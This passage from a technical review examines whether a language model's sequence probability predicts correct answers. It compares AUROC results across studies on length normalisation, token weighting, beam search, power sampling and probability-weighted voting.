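TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test of a model's probabilities because it targets misconceptions that are common in training text. GPT-3 also did no better than chance when it checked its own answers, so sequence probability was not the only score that failed. The columns also cover partly different answers, because each score was used separately to pick answers. For PaLM 2, 48% of the answers picked by sequence probability were right, compared with 59% of those picked by the self-check.

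An AUROC of 0.40 on such questions is a poor basis for predictions about ordinary ones.

### One greedy answer against ten samples

Researchers had mostly treated sequence probability as a baseline for other methods to beat, and some left it out of their comparisons. LM-Polygraph, a software toolkit for estimating uncertainty, included it in 2023. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of uncertainty estimation methods built on the toolkit, and a journal version followed in 2025.

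In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter derived sequence probability from the zero-one score as a measure of uncertainty. They computed it as the log-probability of the greedy answer, without length normalisation, and compared it with five measures of how much ten sampled answers vary, including versions of semantic entropy. The sampling temperature for those five measures was tuned on held-out questions, while the greedy score needs no tuning. The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Falcon Mamba, with 7 billion. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic word problems, with short phrases in one condition and full sentences in another.

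The greedy answer's log-probability had an average AUROC of 0.721, against 0.707 for the best alternative, and it ranked first in 13 of 18 comparisons. The advantage is small. When the system refused the 20% of questions with the most uncertain answers, its accuracy on the rest averaged 72.9% with the greedy score and 72.0% with the best alternative. But even a tie would have been a good result, because the greedy score needs only one answer per question and the others need ten.

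The results differ greatly between kinds of answer and label, which the overall average doesn't show. This table averages the paper's results over the six models and three datasets. Discrete semantic entropy, the strongest competing method, uses only the number of samples, out of ten, in each group of equivalent answers.

| Answers | Labels | Log-probability | Length-normalised log-probability | Discrete semantic entropy |
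|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | Token F1 above 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Short phrases | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Full sentences | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The first two rows describe the same answers with the same scores, so the labels alone account for the difference of 0.11. Word-overlap labels may have inflated the first figure, or errors by the judge may have lowered the second. Only human labels for these answers could show which figure is closer to the truth. The order of the three scores hardly depends on the labels, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the estimate of how strongly the scores predict correctness.

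Correctness is much harder to predict for full sentences. With the judge's labels, the AUROC for sentences ranged from 0.51, for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on NQ-Open, to 0.71, for the base Falcon Mamba on TriviaQA. This would be expected if much of a sentence's probability depends on its wording. The AUROC also varies with the questions. For short answers from the base Llama 3.1 8B, with F1 labels, it was 0.89 on SVAMP, 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on NQ-Open.

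In theory, the score should be based on the most probable answer, which greedy decoding only approximates. Beam search with five beams should come closer, but it did not reliably improve the score. It raised the average AUROC for short answers by less than 0.01 under either set of labels, but lowered it for full sentences from 0.62 to 0.57.

### Whether to divide by length

In all 18 comparisons in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, the plain log-probability had a higher AUROC than its length-normalised version. The paper attributes this to most tokens in an answer being easy to predict, so that averaging dilutes the effect of the few improbable tokens that carry the information. For example, a sentence with nineteen tokens at 0.99 and a name at 0.20 has a plain probability of 0.17 but a length-normalised probability of 0.91. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.7 and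 0.9 has a plain probability of 0.63 and a length-normalised probability of 0.79. Normalising therefore moves the doubtful sentence from below the short answer to above it.

The argument for dividing is that harmless extra words should not count against an answer. In *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) give the example of a model asked what Neil Armstrong did on 20 July 1969. The model repeats the date and mentions Buzz Aldrin before saying that they landed on the Moon. These additions lower the sequence probability but have little to do with whether the answer is right.

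Lin and colleagues scored greedy answers from Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a passage. They labeled the answers by combining judgments from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. These labels matched human annotation on 92% of the sampled answers to Natural Questions and 98% of those to the other two datasets. Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 on Natural Questions and by 0.01 to 0.03 on CoQA, but lowered it by less than 0.01 on TriviaQA.

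Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) made a third comparison in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, testing five models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Falcon families. The plain score averaged 0.715 and the normalised score 0.646.

| Study | Questions | Labels | Comparisons in which the plain score did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* | TriviaQA, SVAMP and NQ-Open, averaged | Token F1 or one judge | 18 of 18 |
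| Nguyen and colleagues | TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 12 of 15 |
| Lin and colleagues | TriviaQA | Two judges | 3 of 3 |
| Lin and colleagues | CoQA and Natural Questions | Two judges | 0 of 6 |

The studies' results differ even for similar models on the same dataset. For Llama 2 13B on Natural Questions, Nguyen and colleagues report 0.737 for the plain score and 0.691 for the normalised one, while Lin and colleagues report 0.666 and 0.695. The two teams generated and labelled answers differently, and Nguyen and colleagues used the chat version of the model.

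Changing only the rule for labelling answers correct can reverse which score predicts correctness better. Nguyen and colleagues varied the ROUGE-L threshold above which Gemma 7B's answers to SciQ, a set of science questions, counted as correct. The normalised score did better at a threshold of 0.3 (0.765 to 0.755), but the plain score did better at 0.5 (0.823 to 0.818). A stricter threshold rejects more of the longer answers, which helps the plain score because it already penalises length.

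But word-overlap labels cannot fully explain the plain score's leads. Its largest leads in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, of up to 0.12, were on full-sentence answers labelled by a judge. Perhaps the models wrote longer sentences when they were wrong, as Mistral did in *The Illusion of Progress*. The plain score would then be partly measuring length, which could be tested by adding answer length to the comparison as a separate score.

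I don't think one version is better in general. With short phrases, the choice made a difference of only 0.004 to 0.015 in the 18 comparisons, so it hardly matters there. For longer answers, reporting a figure for only one version could be misleading.

### Which tokens to score

Both versions count every token, including those unrelated to the fact in question. Alves and Vermeersch avoided this by scoring only the field with the short answer, which raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.80. Both figures are length-normalised, so length alone does not explain the gap. About four fifths of the output was formatting and a more detailed answer that the researchers did not grade.

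The software that enforces a fixed format blocks any token that would break it and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Alves and Vermeersch therefore ran the finished text through the model again, without the restriction, and used the probabilities from that run.

Their result comes from only one small model, Gemma 2 2B, compressed to four bits per parameter, and 98.5% of the 10,705 questions are from SQuAD. A string-matching program labelled an answer correct if it contained the reference answer without being much longer, or if it had a token F1 of at least 0.8. The model probably gives a higher probability to an answer copied from a SQuAD passage than to a paraphrase, and the copy is probably easier to match, so the labelling may make the score look somewhat better. Egen AI, the consulting company that employs both researchers, funded the study, but they were promoting a different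 method and had no obvious reason to make log-probability look good. On six other datasets with passages, labelled by the same rules, the answer field's average AUROC was 0.73.

Ordinary answers have no separate field for the fact. Lin and colleagues proposed contextualised sequence likelihood, which estimates how relevant each token is to the question. It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when processing a later one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights on the earlier tokens. The method has four steps:

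1. Show the model its own answer and ask whether it correctly answers the question.
2. Ignore the verdict, and record how much attention each head pays to each token of the answer.
3. Compute a score from each head on a labelled sample, and keep the ten heads whose scores have the highest AUROC.
4. Average the attention of those ten heads, and use it to weight the log-probabilities of the tokens.

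With aᵢ for the average attention on token i, the score is

score = Σᵢ wᵢ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), where wᵢ = aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ

Equal weights would give the length-normalised log-probability. Asking when Armstrong landed on the Moon moves attention towards the date in the answer, and asking who landed with him moves it towards the names.

On Natural Questions, with the two judges' labels, the weighted score reached 0.74 for Llama 2 13B, 0.78 for Gemma 7B and 0.77 for Mistral 7B. It beat the better of the plain and normalised scores by 0.02 to 0.06. On TriviaQA and CoQA the gain was 0.01 to 0.02. An older method, TokenSAR, weights each token by how much deleting it changes the answer's meaning, and did not always beat the better unweighted score.

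Part of the gain depends on having labels from the same dataset, since Lin and colleagues chose the heads using 1,000 labelled questions. When they chose heads on CoQA and applied them to the other two datasets, the average gain over the normalised score was only 0.01 to 0.02, and for some models it varied by more than that between random splits of the data. Still, all three models improved on both datasets, which supports the idea that the weights capture relevance.

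Another adjustment is to recompute the token probabilities at a different temperature before adding up their logarithms. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) tried this on 13 combinations of model and dataset, in tasks where the answer comes from a retrieved passage. Compared with a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 improved the AUROC on none of the combinations, a temperature of 2 improved it on five, and a temperature of 5 improved it on four. Changing the temperature changed the order of the answers every time, but no value was reliably better. In the same paper, correcting an error in one prompt template lowered the affected model's AUROC by about 0.05, which is as large as many of the gains researchers report for new scores.

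### Using several top answers

A probability of 0.4 could mean that the model has one favourite and many weak alternatives, or that a second answer is almost as likely. Nguyen and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by scoring several answers. They generate ten with a form of beam search that encourages variety, keep the K answers whose probability is at least α, and compute

uncertainty = −log p_K − Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p_K)

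where p₁ is the highest probability, p_K is the lowest one kept, and the sum runs over the K answers. This is a lower bound on the entropy of the model's answers. Every answer outside the top K has a probability of at most p_K, so its contribution to the entropy is at least its own probability times −log p_K. The formula uses this minimum for all the answers it leaves out. With K = 1 it reduces to the negative log-probability of the top answer.

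If the top answer to a question has a probability of 0.40 and no other answer passes the threshold, the uncertainty is 0.92. It rises to 1.00 if a second answer, with a probability of 0.35, also passes.

In the paper's examples, however, the calculation counts repeated answers separately. Asked for the sixth president of the United States, Gemma 7B produced "John Quincy Adams" three times, with a probability of 0.455 each time, and "John Adams" once, with 0.159. The paper reports an uncertainty of 0.40 for this question, but counting each string once would give 1.36. The published figure is still a lower bound on the entropy, but a much looser one, and it falls when the beam search returns the same answer repeatedly. The score therefore mixes probability with a measure of agreement between answers, which may be part of why it works.

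Across five models and three datasets, with answers labelled by ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3, the method had an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the top answer's log-probability. About two thirds of that gain came from two of the 15 model-dataset pairs, both with Llama 2 13B, whose AUROC rose from 0.684 to 0.802 on TriviaQA and from 0.600 to 0.716 on SciQ. The other 13 pairs had an average gain of about 0.01, and three of them had no gain. Nguyen and colleagues also chose α separately for each pair, using about 100 labelled questions. Scoring several answers can help when a model's top probability is a poor guide, but for most of these models the top answer's log-probability did nearly as well.

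### Confident errors

An AUROC summarises the whole ranking, while someone who wants to use answers without review cares mostly about the top of it. Alves and Vermeersch measured how many answers a system could accept while keeping the accepted ones at a chosen accuracy. The score is again Gemma 2 2B's length-normalised probability over the answer field, with string-matching labels:

| Required accuracy | Answers accepted, SQuAD and TruthfulQA | Answers accepted, six other datasets |
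|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.8% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| 97% | 8.4% | 0.1% |

Accepting every answer would give an accuracy of 81% on the first group and 65% on the second. With an AUROC of 0.80, the system can accept most answers at 90% accuracy but few at 95%, because too many wrong answers have scores near the top. Even the 15.4% includes about 80 wrong answers out of about 1,650. On the other datasets the score is almost useless for this purpose, although its average AUROC there is still 0.73. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Alves and Vermeersch chose each threshold using the same answers on which they measured it.

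The model's internal activity contains information about these errors that its token probabilities don't reflect. Alves and Vermeersch trained a simple classifier on that activity, using about 75,000 labelled answers. The classifier could accept 62% of the answers on the first group of questions and 21% on the second while keeping the accepted answers 95% accurate. String matching may have marked some right answers as errors, which would make any score look less accurate among the answers it rates highest. But this would affect the classifier too, so it can't explain the gap between the classifier and the token probabilities.

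Many wrong answers have a low probability, and a threshold on sequence probability easily filters them out. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Gemma 7B which country has the most coastline, its top answer was "Russia", with a probability of 0.147, while the right answer, "Canada", had 0.136. A low score is appropriate here because the model gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities. The dangerous errors are those with a high probability, such as a misconception that the model has learned well. No threshold can remove them without also removing right answers that are equally probable.

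The benchmarks above mostly report averages, which do not show what these confident errors have in common or whether they come from mistakes in the training text, misread questions or faulty labels. Reading the hundred most probable answers marked wrong in a dataset would probably teach more about this than measuring AUROC more precisely.

### Measuring the question instead of the answer

A benchmark with one answer per question can't distinguish a score that tracks whether answers are right from one that tracks how easy the questions are, because answers to easy questions tend to be both probable and right. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, a score that depended only on question difficulty reached 0.83, as high as the average for short answers with F1 labels in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*.

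On real questions, a score can predict correctness fairly well without any access to the answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 8B model to predict whether other models would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The training data were the graded answers of eight models. Given only the question, the predictor was right about 72% of the time, better than always guessing the more common outcome. Adding the chosen answer raised this to 79%, and adding the full response raised it further. The predictor's confidence was the probability it gave to "yes", so the experiment doesn't measure sequence probability.

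Pooling several datasets can add to the effect, because giving higher values to answers from an easier dataset also raises the pooled AUROC. On the six additional datasets in Alves and Vermeersch's study, the length-normalised score had an average AUROC of 0.73 across the separate datasets, but 0.76 when they pooled all the answers. Part of the difference may come from weighting, though, because one dataset supplied about a quarter of the pooled answers.

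All four scores that Zhou and colleagues tested did better at comparing answers to different questions than answers to the same question. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 34 of the 60 combinations of model, dataset and score. One of the scores, which averages the highest log-probability at each step over the response, is close to sequence probability. For a greedy answer, it equals the length-normalised log-probability.

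A fairer benchmark would include a predictor that uses only the question and is trained on other questions from the same dataset, and would report how much adding sequence probability improves its predictions.

### Larger models and access to token probabilities

Larger models do not have clearly more informative probabilities. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters were almost level:

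| Answers and labels | Base 8B | Base 70B | Instruction-tuned 8B | Instruction-tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, token F1 | 0.824 | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.792 |
| Short phrases, judge | 0.726 | 0.723 | 0.722 | 0.699 |
| Full sentences, judge | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.615 | 0.562 |

These are plain log-probabilities, averaged over the three datasets. The larger instruction-tuned model did worse than the smaller one in every row. Label errors may explain some of this, because they lower the AUROC more for a model that is right more often.

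Nguyen and colleagues suggest that stronger models make fewer errors, but that these are subtler and harder to detect. Their results are mixed. In their table, the larger Gemma model has the higher AUROC on two of the three datasets, both for their method and for the top answer's log-probability, although they write that the smaller model outperformed it. The log-probability's AUROC was higher for Falcon 40B than for Falcon 11B on TriviaQA, but lower on SciQ and Natural Questions.

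None of the models in these benchmarks is close to today's strongest. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and the rest are of similar age or older. The most relevant recent evidence concerns agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested whether various scores could predict an agent's failure across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The agent's stated confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85 and was more informative than scores based on token probabilities. Measures of agreement between repeated runs also generally did better when they counted answers than when they used log-probabilities. These results count against sequence probability on long tasks, but they don't show that the same models' probabilities are uninformative for short factual answers.

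Limited access to token probabilities is one obstacle to testing the strongest models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute the probability of every token, but users of a closed model get only the probabilities the provider returns. In 2023, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each step for GPT-3, and none for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so Ren and colleagues had to leave those two models out. Five are enough for a greedy answer, which uses only the most likely token at each step, but often too few for self-evaluation methods. Those methods need the probability of a particular token, such as the letter "E" for "none of the above", which may not be among the five.

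Access to token probabilities has improved since then but is not universal. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* describes them as typically available from modern providers. For cases where a provider returns only text, Alves and Vermeersch trained classifiers on the passage, the question and the answer. These classifiers matched the answer field's log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.80 on their main test and an average of 0.73 on the six other datasets. Answers can therefore be ranked without token probabilities, but the classifiers needed tens of thousands of labelled examples, while sequence probability needs none.

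## Experiments that hold the question fixed or change the decoding method

Researchers can rule out the effect of easy questions by drawing many answers to the same question and checking whether the more probable ones are right more often. They can also switch to a decoding method that produces more probable answers and see whether accuracy rises. Zenn and Geiping did both in June 2026.

### Beam search in machine translation

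The oldest evidence comes from machine translation, where systems commonly used beam search. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, called beams. At each step it extends every beam by every possible next token and keeps only the most probable results. With one beam this is greedy decoding, and with enough beams to discard nothing it would find the most probable output.

Koehn and Knowles (2017) and Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), both cited by Zenn and Geiping, found that translation quality fell as the beam got wider, even though a wider beam takes more computation. Length probably explains part of this. Sequence probability tends to fall with length, so a thorough search favours translations that stop early and leave things out.

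Those systems were far weaker than current language models, so the finding is mainly a precedent. It shows that a search can find more probable text and still make the output worse.

### Eight decoding methods

Zenn and Geiping tested 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, half of them base models and half post-trained. They used up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks:

- MATH500, competition mathematics
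- GPQA, graduate-level science questions with four options
- MMLU, here limited to abstract algebra, anatomy and astronomy
- MedQA, medical exam questions
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions about its form

Four of the decoding methods change the next token's probabilities without considering later tokens. Low-temperature sampling raises the probabilities of likely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds p. ε-sampling drops every token whose probability is below a small cut-off.

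The other four methods look for responses that are probable as a whole. Two of them are beam search and best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the most probable. The remaining two approximate the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete response to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one. Scalable power sampling writes a response in blocks and generates trial continuations of each candidate block to estimate how probable the rest of the response would be. Power-SMC, introduced in *Power-SMC* (2026), extends many partial responses in parallel, weights them, and periodically replaces those with low weights with copies of those with high weights.

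Low temperature and the power distribution are easy to confuse. Suppose a response starts with token A with probability 0.4 and with token B with probability 0.6. Only one continuation can follow A, while three equally likely continuations can follow B, so the complete responses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities of the first token, so the response starts with A 31% of the time. The power distribution with α = 2 squares and rescales the probabilities of complete responses, so the response starts with A 57% of the time. Low temperature favours B because B is the more likely first token, even though each response that starts with B is less probable than the one that starts with A.

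### What happened to accuracy

Zenn and Geiping found a mostly positive correlation between log-probability and correctness when they compared answers to different questions. The correlation was strongest on MATH500, and it depended on the benchmark and on whether the model was post-trained, but hardly at all on the decoding method. On IFEval, it was negative for base models, often strongly so, and slightly positive for post-trained models. A base model gives high probability to ordinary-looking text, but instructions about form often require something unusual, so its most probable responses may not follow them.

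The correlation across questions also tended to be higher where accuracy was higher. Over all combinations of dataset, method and model, that correlation and accuracy had a correlation of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones.

Moving a decoding method's setting from one end of its range to the other almost always made the responses more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. For every method, the direction of the change in accuracy varied across models and benchmarks.

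Comparisons between methods didn't show that more probable responses were reliably more accurate either. The baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.25, and every other method used its best setting, chosen with knowledge of the results. Even with that advantage, none reliably beat the baseline across benchmarks. The two power-sampling methods reliably produced more probable responses, but these were not always more accurate. The token-by-token methods often produced less probable responses that were more accurate.

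Beam search did badly, but in a different way than in translation. The software divides each beam's log-probability by its length, and the search returned very long responses with low total probability. In an undated conference abstract, Zenn and Geiping write that beam search and best-of-N often give more probable but less correct responses. In the longer paper, however, beam search's responses were usually less probable as well. The abstract is also more favourable to power sampling than the longer paper is, describing its responses as often both more probable and more correct than the baseline's.

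To compare responses to the same question, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and computed one correlation per prompt. These correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. Prompts that a model answered correctly more often tended to have higher correlations, though with a lot of overlap.

### How large the correlations are

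The correlations between questions make the link between log-probability and accuracy look stronger than it is. Zenn and Geiping sorted the responses into ten equal groups by log-probability, then correlated the groups' average log-probabilities with their accuracies. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual responses.

If accuracy rose steadily from 35% for the least probable of 500 responses to 65% for the most probable, and log-probabilities were evenly spread, the correlation over ten groups would typically be close to 0.8. But the AUROC would be only 0.60, and the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of individual responses with their labels, would be only 0.17. The paper's Spearman correlations show the same pattern as its grouped correlations but are less extreme.

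Spearman correlations are easier to interpret after conversion to an AUROC. If a share q of the responses is right and no two have the same probability, then

ρ = (AUROC − 0.5) × √(12 × q × (1 − q))

When half the responses are right, ρ is 0.87 if every right response scores higher than every wrong one. (The paper gives this maximum as √0.5, or 0.71, which is too low.) When only one of 32 responses is right, ρ cannot exceed 0.30. The same AUROC therefore gives a smaller ρ when nearly all responses are wrong, which may explain some of the rise in ρ with accuracy. This effect can't explain the negative correlations, because a score with an AUROC above 0.5 has a positive ρ at any accuracy.

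Even if probability and correctness were unrelated, correlations computed within a prompt from 32 responses would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. So the spread around zero is not evidence that higher probability goes with right answers on some prompts and wrong answers on others. The average correlation across prompts is more informative, and a modest positive average is easy to miss against that much noise.

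### What the design leaves out

The probabilities in this study cover whole responses, including the written reasoning. On a multiple-choice question, the model may write several hundred tokens before it gives a letter, and the wording of those tokens largely determines the total probability. A weak link between that total and whether the letter is right doesn't show that the probability of the letter itself is uninformative. Dividing by length made little difference to the Spearman correlations between questions. It reversed some comparisons between methods, but there was still no consistent pattern.

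Multiple choice also weakens the measured link, because a wrong line of reasoning can end in the right letter. Suppose a model knows the answer to 20% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets another 20% right by luck, so half of its right answers are guesses. If lucky guesses are no more probable than unlucky ones, this halves the AUROC's margin above 0.5. Lucky guesses are much rarer on MATH500, which may be one reason it stands out. This can't be the whole reason, because HumanEval has no options to guess from and its correlations within prompts still averaged about zero.

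Comparisons between methods and settings count only the direction of a change. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points, so many of the small rises and falls could be noise. They would also split evenly if most settings made no real difference. The results still support the practical advice not to expect higher accuracy just because a new setting gives more probable text, but they are weaker evidence that raising probability does harm.

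The largest models have about 8 billion parameters, and responses stop at 3,072 tokens. Zenn and Geiping turned off the Qwen3 models' long reasoning mode for the main experiments because the models often reached that limit before giving an answer. None of the six benchmarks consists of short factual questions like those in TriviaQA, so the result within prompts is weak evidence about whether "Shylock" tends to be more probable than "Jessica".

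### Power sampling and the choice of baseline

Eight months earlier, power sampling had looked like strong evidence for the opposite view. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced a way to sample from a language model's power distribution. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It then compares the new version with the old one, using their sequence probabilities raised to the power α and a correction for how likely each rewrite was. A more probable version usually replaces the old one, and a less probable one sometimes does. After ten attempts, the program adds another block. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

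The table gives accuracy in per cent for ordinary sampling, then sampling at a temperature of 0.25, then power sampling with α = 4:

| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.6 → 69.0 → 74.8 | 32.9 → 51.2 → 57.3 | 27.8 → 35.3 → 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.8 → 62.8 → 70.6 | 32.9 → 52.4 → 62.2 | 27.8 → 30.3 → 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 40.0 → 47.8 → 50.8 | 21.3 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 27.3 → 29.3 → 36.4 |

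Both steps raised accuracy in all nine cases, but some of the gains are small given the number of questions. On the 198 GPQA questions used, the last step gave Qwen2.5 7B three more right answers.

This method uses the probability of the whole sequence, so it does test the link between probability and correctness. But lowering the temperature accounts for 62% to 77% of the total gain in eight of the nine cases. Zenn and Geiping's baseline already included that part of the gain, and they also sampled their 32 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.25. At a temperature of 1, a small model often picks a poor token that leads its reasoning astray, so making responses more probable helps a lot. Favoring the more probable responses may help little when all of them are already fairly probable.

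The two sets of results are therefore largely compatible. Sharpening can help at first and then stop helping, as the covariance identity implies. Karan and Du found that accuracy on MATH500 was highest at α = 4 and fairly stable beyond α = 2, and they write that directly maximising likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning.

Karan and Du found that power sampling improved on low-temperature sampling on all three benchmarks, while Zenn and Geiping found gains mainly on MATH500. The two studies used different algorithms to approximate the power distribution, and those algorithms may not work as intended. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) examined three such algorithms in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. In one test of Power-SMC with 64 parallel responses, the effective number of responses fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final responses had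 only six distinct beginnings among them. Changing α made little difference to how probable the results were.

Talwar and colleagues then tried a simpler search that keeps and copies the most probable partial responses at regular intervals. It reproduced most of the gains. They attribute the benefit to selecting probable text and say the exact power distribution matters little. Their explanation still requires that, on tasks where the search works, more probable responses to the same prompt tend to be right more often. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, gives this link as the general motivation for sharpening. The measurements support the link for competition mathematics, but not as a general rule.

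### Weighting votes by probability

Many systems sample several responses and return the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency. This method already combines evidence from different lines of reasoning that reach the same answer. Giving more probable responses more weight in the vote should help if those responses are right more often.

Zenn and Geiping tried this with Qwen3 models on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU. When responses were sampled at low temperature, a plain majority vote mostly beat a vote weighted by probability. One problem is that raw sequence probabilities give very uneven weights. If two long responses differ by 10 in log-probability, the more probable one counts about 22,000 times as much, so the weighted vote is nearly the same as picking the most probable response.

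Taubenfeld and colleagues got better results with gentler weights. They used length-normalised probability and passed it through a function whose sharpness they tuned on a tenth of the questions. Ten weighted votes were then as accurate as 14.6 plain ones on average, a saving of 31%, and accuracy was 0.8% higher in relative terms for the same number of responses. The average gain was positive on all four of their datasets:

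| Dataset | Relative gain in accuracy with ten responses |
|---|---|
| MATH | 1.2% |
| Big-Bench Hard | 0.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.6% |
| GSM8K | 0.5% |

In pairs of a right and a wrong response to the same question, the right one had the higher length-normalised probability 59.0% of the time. This only mildly contradicts the idea that probability doesn't help distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question. For a prompt with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, 59% corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.16, less than the standard deviation that chance alone produces with 32 responses. Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested models of up to 123 billion parameters, and two of their four datasets are mathematical, the area where Zenn and Geiping found an exception to their own result.

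Confidence is much less useful when it replaces the vote. The best confidence score in Taubenfeld and colleagues' comparison was the probability the model gave, when asked, that a response was correct. Picking the response with the highest score out of ten lowered accuracy by 4.5% relative to a majority vote.

Another approach is to sample responses from the power distribution and take a plain vote. Zenn and Geiping found that this mostly helped on MATH500 and hurt on GPQA and MMLU. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, compared votes among eight responses on three models and three benchmarks. Power sampling with α = 4 lowered the score in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

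The losses can occur even when individual responses become more accurate. Suppose three lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, each with a probability of 0.10, and one leads to a particular wrong answer with a probability of 0.20. Fifty others, at 0.01 each, lead to fifty different wrong answers. The right answer has a total probability of 0.30, so it wins a vote among many responses. With α = 2 its total rises to 0.40, so a single response is more likely to be right. But the probability of the leading wrong answer rises from 0.20 to 0.53, so that answer wins the vote.

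The same α also has very different effects on different prompts, as Yang and colleagues point out. Setting α = 4 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 20 if their log-probabilities differ by 1, and by more than three million if they differ by 5. To fix this, they replace log-probability with a response's rank among responses to the same prompt, and stop increasing the weight near the top. Votes weighted this way did better than ordinary voting. Like the tuned weights of Taubenfeld and colleagues, this method favors more probable responses only mildly.

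### Confidence scores that are not sequence probability

Two well-known methods from 2025 also seem to show that a model's probabilities can pick out right answers to a question. Both measure how concentrated the model's predictions are across all the leading candidates for each token, including those it didn't choose. They don't use the probability of the answer.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define the confidence at one token as

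C = −(1/k) × Σⱼ log P(j)

where the sum runs over the k most probable tokens. Suppose k is 3 and the model picks a token with a probability of 0.5. If the next two have 0.49 and 0.01, C is 2.00, and if they have 0.25 each, C is 1.16. The token contributes the same factor of 0.5 to sequence probability in both cases. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, use the whole vocabulary in place of the top k, which gives the same quantity up to a constant. They call its average over the response self-certainty.

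Kang and colleagues also tested perplexity, which is based on sequence probability. They drew up to 64 responses per question from Llama 3.1 8B and used each score to pick one. On a set of recent mathematics problems, picking the response with the lowest perplexity improved accuracy when there were few candidates, but accuracy levelled off or fell beyond 16. With self-certainty, accuracy kept improving up to 64. Choosing by perplexity tended to select long responses and those that never reached an answer, for example because they repeated themselves. But the comparison left out responses without an extractable answer, so these can't explain the decline. Choosing from more candidates selects more strongly for probability, so the pattern fits the other evidence that a mild preference for probable text works better than a strong one.

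Even self-certainty was less accurate than a majority vote. With 64 responses to each question in the MATH dataset, choosing the response with the highest self-certainty gave an accuracy of 56.7%, compared with 63.4% for a majority vote. Taking the first response that had an answer gave 49.1%. A vote that gave more votes to responses ranked higher by self-certainty reached 64.1% with the best of several settings.

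Fu and colleagues sampled 512 responses per question from larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. Weighting each vote by the response's average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the weights were too similar. Keeping only the 10% of responses with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens had a larger effect, raising accuracy in 11 of the 14 combinations and lowering it in three. On one 30-problem competition, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.9% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% for GPT-OSS 120B. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to overconfidence on problems the model gets wrong.

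These results are consistent with the finding that sequence probability is a poor guide to which answers to the same question are right. They suggest that the individual token probabilities hold more information about correctness than their product does, and that some of this information is in particular parts of the reasoning.

### Training a model on its own likely answers

If more probable answers were reliably better, a model could improve by training on its own most probable answers, without anyone checking them. Zenn and Geiping tried this with the Qwen3 base models, using best-of-N and the two power-sampling methods to produce the training answers. They trained on half of each benchmark's prompts and tested on the other half.

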